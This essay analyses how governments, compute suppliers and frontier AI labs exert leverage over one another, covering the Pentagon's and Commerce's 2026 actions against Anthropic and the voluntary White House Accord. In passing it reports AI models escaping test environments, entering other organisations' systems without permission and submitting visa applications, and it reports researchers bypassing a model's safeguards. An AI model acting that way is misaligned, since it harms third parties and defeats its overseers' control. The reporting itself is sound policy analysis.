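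*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) applies this reasoning to the whole world economy. In its basic model, a dominant state sells a financial service that becomes more productive as more countries use it, and every other country has its own less efficient version. Governments first set taxes and subsidies on both services. The dominant state then makes take-it-or-leave-it demands of firms, and production follows.

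The other governments know that the dominant state will take everything their economies gain from its service. They also know that using the service keeps their domestic alternatives small and inefficient, which weakens their position if they refuse a demand. Each government therefore bans the foreign service and subsidises the domestic one. The dominant state loses all its power, and every country is worse off than if no state had been able to coerce the others.

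Clayton and colleagues call this result stark, and in their general model countries tend to move away from the dominant state without necessarily cutting all ties. Countries can probably separate even less when it comes to compute. Many could run their own payment system, but very few could produce a substitute for Nvidia's best chips, so a ban on foreign compute would harm them much more than a ban on foreign payment systems.

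In the model, the dominant state can keep other countries using its service by binding itself to take only a small enough fraction of the value that firms get from access. It gains more this way than it would without the commitment. In the lab's case, a limit of 45% of the project's value would be low enough. Clayton and colleagues suggest that institutions such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization partly served as this kind of commitment for the United States. They think weaker commitment to such rules may be one reason states have made more economic threats in recent years.

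A compute supplier could bind itself by signing a long contract with heavy penalties, or by letting an outside arbiter decide whether it may cut off a customer. It could also offer a reward, for example extra capacity that raises the project's value from 100 to 120. Conditions that reduce that value by 65 would still leave the lab with 55, so it would have no reason to build an alternative. Clayton and colleagues (2025) point out that such rewards cost the state offering them money but drive fewer targets away, because they leave the target's outside option unchanged. Threats are partly self-defeating when the bargain repeats, because a target that refuses once also escapes all later demands.

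### Where leverage fails

Substitutes are the most familiar limit on this leverage. Akimitsu cites research on natural disasters which found that customers of a stricken supplier lost most when its product was specific and hard to replace. According to Clayton and colleagues, there is a large difference between controlling 95% and 85% of an input, because the extra 10% can give a medium-sized economy a workable alternative. Diversification therefore helps the target most when a supplier has almost the whole market. With σ at 4 in the Clayton formula, a fall in the controlled share from 95% to 85% raises the output that the target keeps from 37% to 53%, but a further fall to 75% raises it only to 63%.

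Customers can switch AI models much more easily than cloud providers. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, reports that in Britain fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year, and 59% of organisations name the difficulty and expense of switching as their main concern about the market. Some customers presumably stay because they are satisfied, so the first figure overstates how trapped they are. Services such as OpenRouter make it easier to switch between models, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. A threat to withhold a model is therefore usually weaker than a threat to withhold the compute that runs it.

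A threat also fails if carrying it out would hurt the supplier too much. Suppose the supplier would lose 30 in sales by cutting off the lab, but expects only 10 in harm to itself from selling without safety conditions. If the lab refuses the conditions, the supplier is better off selling anyway, and a lab that knows this will refuse. The supplier may still cut off the lab if other customers are watching, because giving in once invites more refusals. A state must also consider retaliation. According to Henry Farrell's article *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, the United States has scaled back some of its threats so that China, which dominates rare earths, does not cripple parts of American industry.

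Divided control can leave several strong suppliers with almost no leverage. Suppose two cloud owners have equally good compute, and a lab would lose 5 by switching between them. Neither owner can impose conditions that would make the lab lose more than 5, although together they could demand 60. Each also has a reason to drop its conditions to win the other's customers. Governments have the same difficulty. When the United States and its partners stopped buying much of Russia's oil and gas after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, China and India remained large buyers. Russia also obtained Western goods through Turkey and Central Asia.

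Clayton and colleagues represent such leaks with π, the probability that the threat works once carried out. The most a target will accept is its loss multiplied by π. If the lab has a 30% chance of getting the same compute through a middleman, π is 0.7 and the lab will accept conditions that cost it at most 42.

Safety conditions are also weak because a supplier often cannot tell whether a lab is keeping them. If the supplier detects half of all breaches, a lab that cheats loses only 30 of the 60 on average, so it will keep conditions that cost up to 30. If the lab could also evade the cut-off 30% of the time, the limit would fall to 21. Even a cloud owner that meters a lab's compute use learns little about whether the lab tested its model properly or acted on the results.

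False accusations also weaken leverage, because they make compliance a less reliable way to keep the compute. If the lab sees a one-in-three chance that the supplier will cut it off even if it complies, complying protects only two-thirds of the 60, and the lab will accept no more than 40.

Finally, the target may value the forbidden act more than what it would lose by refusing. Suppose the supplier demands that the lab hold back a new model, and the lab values the release at 70. The lab will refuse and accept the loss of 60. If the supplier doesn't know whether the lab values the release at 30 or 70, it may make the demand, be refused and have to carry out its threat. Clayton and colleagues explain some real sanctions this way. If states knew what their targets would accept, they would demand no more than that and never have to impose the penalty. A target might even comply before anyone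 openly threatened it. Visible sanctions therefore tend to be threats that failed, so counting them would understate how much states achieve through leverage. States also impose sanctions for other reasons, such as weakening an enemy's economy.

Frontier labs in a race may well value an early release very highly, and so may a government that regards AI as vital to its security. Leverage over them is more likely to secure conditions that are easy to meet, such as incident reporting, than a pause.

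### What the holder wants

Nothing in these models gives the holder of leverage a reason to care about safety. The holder could use the same threat to obtain a safety test, a higher price, a trade concession or a vote at the United Nations. The Biden administration's 2025 framework for AI exports, which the Trump administration later rescinded, sorted countries into three tiers by how closely they aligned with American interests. Clayton and colleagues quote a Carnegie Endowment analysis that describes the framework as using exports "as leverage to extract geopolitical and technological concessions".

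These aims compete. If the supplier has bound itself to a limit of 45 and has already taken 30 through a higher price, it has only 15 left for safety conditions. A company that asks for more safety gives up revenue, or market share if its rivals ask for less. A government that attaches conditions to export licences gives up mainly other people's revenue, but also whatever else it could have asked for, such as lower tariffs on its exports.

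A demand in one dispute can also weaken the supplier's position in the next. If the supplier presses the lab for 60 over something unrelated to safety and the lab responds by building its alternative, the supplier can demand at most 25 when it later wants safety tests, because the lab will still have that alternative. Farrell accuses the United States of running down its technological and economic power in this way for short-term deals.

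Using leverage occasionally can also make later threats more credible, even though it encourages targets to find alternatives. A state that never carries out a threat may find that nobody believes the next one, while accepting a loss to punish a refusal shows that it is serious. Sim and colleagues recommend keeping leverage as a deterrent rather than using it routinely. This is difficult with safety standards, because a supplier that wants every new model tested has to repeat its demand with each release, and each time the lab may decide that an alternative would be cheaper.

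## What a government can force on the labs it hosts

All five labs whose compute use Epoch AI estimated are under American law, so the United States is the clearest test of what a host state (the state whose law governs a lab or the owner of its compute) can obtain from a lab. The US government used its powers against one of the five, Anthropic, twice in 2026. In February the Pentagon tried to make the company drop two restrictions on military use of its models. In June the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw its two newest models over a weakness in their safeguards.

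### The legal instruments

Requiring export licences gives a government a veto over what a company sends abroad. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need a licence. It can publish a general rule or write privately to tell one company that a particular kind of transaction needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before announcing wider restrictions.

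Controls on chip sales rest on the same law and directly target foreign buyers. They affect a domestic lab mainly when a supplier wants to build a data centre abroad, or when they hold back a foreign competitor. They are poorly suited to keeping chips from a domestic lab, because a sale inside the country is not normally an export.

Permits for power plants, grid connections and data centres affect a lab's future compute. New power plants already wait years for a grid connection, so faster approval is a valuable offer. However, state and local bodies hold much of the permitting authority, and the applicant is often a data-centre owner rather than the lab. Withholding a permit would also have little effect on a model that is about to be released.

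As a customer, a government can write conditions into its contracts and buy elsewhere if a lab refuses them, in which case the lab loses only that business. Two American statutes go further by letting the Pentagon exclude a company as a "supply chain risk". Congress passed the older one, now known as section 3252, because it feared that adversaries would sabotage military systems through a global technology industry. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power, which the Yale Journal on Regulation describes as rarely used.

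The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. It also lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities, so the government could in principle use it to steer compute towards one lab and away from another.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's restrictions

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical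 means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

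Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that relied on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

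Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have applied to Anthropic's rented compute. Amazon and Google, two of the company's suppliers, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon and would have had to choose between the two customers. Clayton and colleagues describe this kind of combined threat. But the formal designation in early March excluded Anthropic only from certain military procurement, and Lin later found that Hegseth had no authority to order what she called a secondary boycott.

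The threat was still expensive. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about dealing with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but it kept both restrictions. The Pentagon also seems to have wanted the model badly. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" while saying he had other vendors, and the day after the formal designation his under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's new cybersecurity model.

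Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it a fair process. She also held that the designation did not meet the requirements of section 3252. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during an operation. When it emerged that the company could not access a model once the military had installed it, the government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin saw no evidence that it would, and noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

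On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found much the same fear reasonable and upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for a national-security risk in the continued use of Claude.

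The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with contractors and civilian agencies. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal against her ruling was likely. In October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case there, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed that case as ongoing in mid-November. Samuel Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

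### The June order

On 2 June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary arrangement for reviewing frontier models before release. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. The American and British governments had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

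Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its compute, then found a way around some of those safeguards, and the White House learned of it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

The order arrived in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm Washington time. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes.

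A ban on foreign users became a worldwide shutdown because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Besides blocking foreign internet addresses, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of every user in the United States and keep the models from its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day.

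The letter to Anthropic contained no details of what the government feared. Sacks said publicly that the weakness opened up the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put keeping a consumer product on sale ahead of safety. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. It thought no developer could currently build perfect safeguards, and argued that recalling every model with a narrow weakness would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

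Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), his second letter did not exempt Fable 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

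### Whether the law allowed it

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written three days after the order and before the letter was public, called the legal framework plausible on its face. Export law covers intangible technology as well as goods, and a model's weights (its parameters) fit that category well. But Fable 5's weights stay on Anthropic's servers when someone uses the model, so a rule about weights would have affected foreign employees who handle them, not ordinary users.

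Commerce therefore had to treat the use of a model as an export of it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and in 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access alone does not count. A user of Fable sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code. Commerce could respond that foreign labs can train their own models on large numbers of these answers, a practice called distillation. However, the rule on deemed exports excludes the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

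The bureau's past advice also counts against the order. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The letter's legal citations also didn't fit the order well. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specified countries such as China and Russia, yet he applied the order to every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. He also cited a broader power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, though that power still requires an export. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services,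 but calls a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented.

Another theory is that particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. This avoids the problem of "release", because the user clearly receives the answer, but Commerce had placed its controls on whole models rather than on particular answers. Emergency sanctions powers would have been no safer legally, because Congress exempted "informational materials" from them.

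On this evidence, the authority was a weak basis for what Commerce did and better suited to a narrower order that would not have closed the service. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The weakness of the law was little immediate help to Anthropic. Breaking export controls can be a crime, so the company had to obey first and argue afterwards, and it could not have sold its best products while a court heard the case.

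### What each side paid

Anthropic complied with Commerce's demand within hours, after holding out against the Pentagon for months. This was partly because Anthropic could replace military customers with commercial ones but had no substitute for permission to operate. The demands also differed, since the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to abandon limits that the company called essential, while Commerce wanted tighter safeguards, which Anthropic already worked on.

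Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the company's concessions. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported weakness in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming work more often. It promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious failures, and staff and compute for joint research. Some of this extended nearly two years of existing cooperation. The promise of compute means that, in a dispute over safety, a state with legal authority over a lab can obtain some use of the lab's chips without buying any.

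It is doubtful that the public became much safer. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. These models included Anthropic's older and smaller ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which no order to an American lab can withdraw. Anthropic also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and Commerce has not published a technical case to compare it with.

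The shutdown hurt the government as well. The models were among the best tools for finding and repairing weaknesses in software, and critics quoted by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, complained that the order had taken them "away from defenders". Lutnick first restored access for organisations protecting critical infrastructure, which suggests that officials felt this loss. Rozenshtein adds that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, and foreign customers began to ask whether they could depend on it. Sacks, quoted by InfoQ (2026), wanted the fix made and the model back on sale "as soon as possible". Because a shutdown harms the government more each week it lasts, threatening one is useful for getting a quick repair but much less useful for enforcing a long pause.

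No general safety standard came out of the episode. Lutnick's letter of 30 June refers to Anthropic's promises to report risks and to work with officials on protocols for releasing present and future models. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change. Anthropic therefore cannot quietly drop the promises, but they bind only Anthropic, and Commerce decides whether it has kept them. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Both the scale and the White House Accord that leading companies signed in September are voluntary.

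The order may nonetheless have changed other labs' behaviour. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to Mayer Brown, the developer called this a short-term step. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that releasing a frontier model now requires the government's permission, whether or not the law requires it.

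### Enforcement or discretion

Supporters of government oversight can take some encouragement from the June order. Until then, nobody knew whether a government could stop a frontier model that was already on sale, and the Commerce Department did it in an evening with one letter. CEPA, a Washington think tank critical of the order, concedes that voluntary frameworks may need "tools with real coercive weight" behind them. The law professor Théodore Christakis writes in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a response to a legitimate cybersecurity concern, though possibly a disproportionate one. Officials asked for a fix, got it and withdrew the controls after 18 days, which fits that view and makes it unlikely that the government meant to ruin Anthropic.

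The argument that officials chose Anthropic for political reasons rests on their treatment of comparable models and on the company's history with the administration. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Fable 5 had been through government testing before its release, and Anthropic was already suing the administration. Hegseth said the June order proved he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. None of this shows why Lutnick acted. Lin's finding of retaliation concerns the measures taken in February and March, and the D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's constitutional challenges to the designation it reviewed.

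Whatever the government's motive, another lab would struggle to learn a rule from these events. Within four months, the government had threatened Anthropic for restricting the use of its models too much and shut down two of them because Anthropic restricted their use too little. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said the June settlement was meant to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which could mean better safeguards or fewer objections to military work. The two demands can be consistent, because a state may want dangerous tools kept from its enemies and available to its own forces. In that case, the standard protects the state's freedom of action but only some of what people mean by AI safety.

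Unpredictable punishment also weakens a government's leverage, as false accusations do, because complying no longer keeps a lab out of trouble. Lin concluded from the government's filings that accepting the Pentagon's terms in February would not by itself have spared Anthropic the measures against it, because officials said they feared secret tampering whatever the contract allowed. Labs that fear such punishment also have reason to keep quiet, and 38 people working in AI told Lin's court that the measures threatened to discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a supply chain risk.

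The selective reading therefore explains how the power works better than it explains why officials used it. The events in June showed that a host state can enforce a safety demand, but the government relied on export laws, which contain no test for whether a model is safe. It thus only half met Farrell and Newman's condition that a government needs both jurisdiction and laws fit for the purpose.

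Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for safeguards against political favouritism in any blocking power. Rozenshtein likewise argues that Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government intends to switch models on and off. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step within existing law: Commerce would publish the technical abilities that trigger a control. Labs could then test for those abilities before a launch, and officials who wanted to single out one company would have to explain why its competitors' models fell below the threshold.

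## What frontier labs can refuse or extract from governments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety agreement that the head of one of the companies had drafted. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, even though the Commerce Department had shown three months earlier that it could compel a lab, when it forced Anthropic to take two models off the market. The government may have settled for promises partly because of what the United States would lose if the labs stopped cooperating. The country relies on them for investment, services and information, and Trump believes that it also needs them to stay ahead of China.

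### What a lab can withhold

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% between July and September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that investment in AI was one reason the government revised its estimate upwards. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the boom has also raised share prices and, with them, spending by richer households.

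A lab takes part in this boom mainly as a customer. A threat to withhold its next order for compute wouldn't be very credible, because a lab that stopped buying compute would fall behind its competitors. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate national-security agreements with companies at the US Treasury, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that Anthropic has already committed huge amounts of its cash to infrastructure.

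Data-centre owners can more plausibly threaten to build elsewhere. In September Trump made the threat for them, suggesting that if local opposition continued, data centres would be "forced to go overseas or other locations". Lindblom described how officials anticipate businesses' reactions in this way.

Government agencies also use the labs' models, and a lab can withdraw its service or withhold its newest model. Trump gave agencies six months to stop using Claude, which is a rough official estimate of how long it takes to replace one lab. The government may be the more dependent side. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million, about 4% of the $4.6 billion that Martin gives as the company's 2025 revenue. Still, several labs sell comparable models, so one lab acting alone cannot demand much. A cloud owner has more leverage, because an agency can switch models far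 more easily than it can move its data and software to another cloud.

A lab also knows things that officials can learn only with its help, such as test results, failures during training and the warnings of its own staff. Trump gave this as a reason for letting the companies police themselves. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that he told reporters the models are "very complex" and very hard for anyone to come and get into. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. An outsider cannot tell from this count how many cases a company missed or kept quiet. OpenAI's executives dismissed their own staff's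 safety concerns, and some months later the company's models were breaking into other organisations' computers. The public learned of this from a New York Times investigation, which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises.

Governments can narrow this gap. Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, provides for classified benchmarks of AI models. But the White House has been secretive too. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, because Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules.

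In the argument about China, the lab predicts a loss instead of threatening one. It says that if a safety rule slows it down, its government will go without its next advance while Chinese labs carry on. The available measures of who is ahead conflict. Chinese organisations released more frontier models than American organisations did in 2025, but Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. On the day of the accord, Trump said that the race would have no "second place" and that the United States was "leading by a lot". A large lead should leave time for some weeks of testing.

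Some labs have weakened the argument that a testing requirement would lose the race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September calling on the industry to pace frontier development. OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". A company that can pause by choice will find it harder to make that argument. It could still object to a rule that applied only to it, because its American competitors would then overtake it.

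### Campaign money and personal access

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a Trump-aligned political committee, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Donations and lobbying are instrumental power, which someone must decide to use and which works for an oil company as well as for an AI lab. A lab would keep its structural power even if its executives stopped donating, because the government would still need its investment and models.

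The two are hard to tell apart when executives have lunch with the president. Anthropic is a partial test, because its relations with the administration were much worse than OpenAI's. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", yet Amodei signed the same text as Brockman. Donations therefore probably did not get OpenAI easier terms than Anthropic got, though they may have helped make the terms easy for everyone.

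### The terms of the accord

The idea for the accord came out of a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, where Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the executives' next lunch with Trump. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the accord. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft came to the lunch, but neither company signed.

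The document runs to fewer than 400 words, by the count in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The signatories "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces most of the wording:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It looks especially at cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
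- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes a separate assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

Martin writes that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a real agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. He finds the accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Mascellino reads it more generously, as a commitment to the four steps whether or not they become law. The signatories did write that "it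 may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about boards is weaker, since the companies "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board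 committee by the same date, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

### What is missing

In Martin's old job, the law required any security agreement with a company to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The December dates make part of the accord verifiable, because it will be clear on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. The accord's effectiveness depends on the companies' own choices, since they hire their own auditors and write their own minimum standards. Stan notes that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

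The accord also sets no penalty for missing a date. Trump listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch wrongdoing. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Private lawsuits may do some of the enforcing. OpenAI faces a class action in California over its models' hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A public promise to hire auditors could help future plaintiffs argue that a careful company would have hired them.

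The task force has relied on informal pressure. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that it took its first action in October, after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning had some force even without a penalty, because the government had shut down two models in June.

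Opinions of the accord depend a good deal on what people would put in its place. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. Martin objects that it does nothing to change commercial incentives. A lab has limited money, staff and compute, and moving them into safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on capability. An auditor's report changes that calculation only if a bad one harms the company.

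### What the companies gained

On the day of the accord, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly, despite opposition from voters of both parties in many communities. He predicted that the centres would become "very popular" and said the companies would make "massive contributions" to the places where they build, such as by supporting local schools or reducing energy costs. The executives gained the president's public backing five weeks before the midterm elections and offered communities money in return.

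The understanding about data centres was worth less than it sounds. Trump already supported data centres, and he lacks the authority to grant many of the permits. All four of the accord's substantive points concern safety, so the understanding exists only in remarks to reporters.

The companies may have gained more from the text itself. If Congress writes the four steps into law, it will start from a draft the industry wrote. The promise to meet regularly could also protect the companies from competition law, which limits what rivals may agree among themselves. Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that labs could work together on safety. Martin thinks it is unclear whether Trump's signature endorses that request, but says companies could plausibly take the signature as a signal that federal enforcers would ignore such cooperation.

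### Who kept the terms weak

One explanation of the accord is that the companies held regulation down to what they would accept. The other is that the administration did not want more. A simple formula shows why the text alone cannot settle it. Let g be the strictest terms the government wants, and f the strictest terms that the least willing signatory would accept without compulsion. The strictness of a voluntary accord is then

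s = min(g, f)

Suppose the accord scores 3 out of 10 for strictness. The government might have wanted 8 while one company refused to go above 3, or every company might have accepted 6 while the government wanted only 3. The text would be the same in both cases, so showing whether a company limited the terms requires other evidence.

Zuckerberg's role as drafter fits the first explanation. He described the result as an accord "that the whole industry could come to", and terms set by the least willing company would match that description. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign even this text, so it may have been close to the most that some companies would accept, although the two may have had other reasons for not signing.

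Other evidence also suggests that the government wanted little. Hours before the accord appeared, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said the government would not support calls for "guardrails". He still opposes federal legislation. The review arrangement he set up in June was already voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). At least one signatory would have accepted much more, since Amodei had called for mandatory third-party testing.

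When officials asked for dates at the December meeting, all six companies gave them, so their limit that month was above the September terms. It was probably above them in September too, unless the autumn's incidents had changed the companies' minds. The formula also applies only to voluntary deals. A government willing to use compulsion can go beyond f, as the Commerce Department did in June.

After obtaining voluntary commitments from AI labs in 2023, the Biden administration ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. The leading labs were largely the same under both presidents, and the biggest change was the president's view of regulation. The two periods are only roughly comparable because the economy depended much less on AI investment in 2023.

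The administration's own preference seems to have set the limit, and the companies chose the wording within it. The companies may still have had structural power, because their importance may have shaped that preference. Trump justified his position by citing growth and the race with China, both of which a government would fear losing. Public opinion favored more caution. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Trump may have resisted this opinion shortly before an election because he sincerely believes in rapid growth, or because he was afraid to endanger it.

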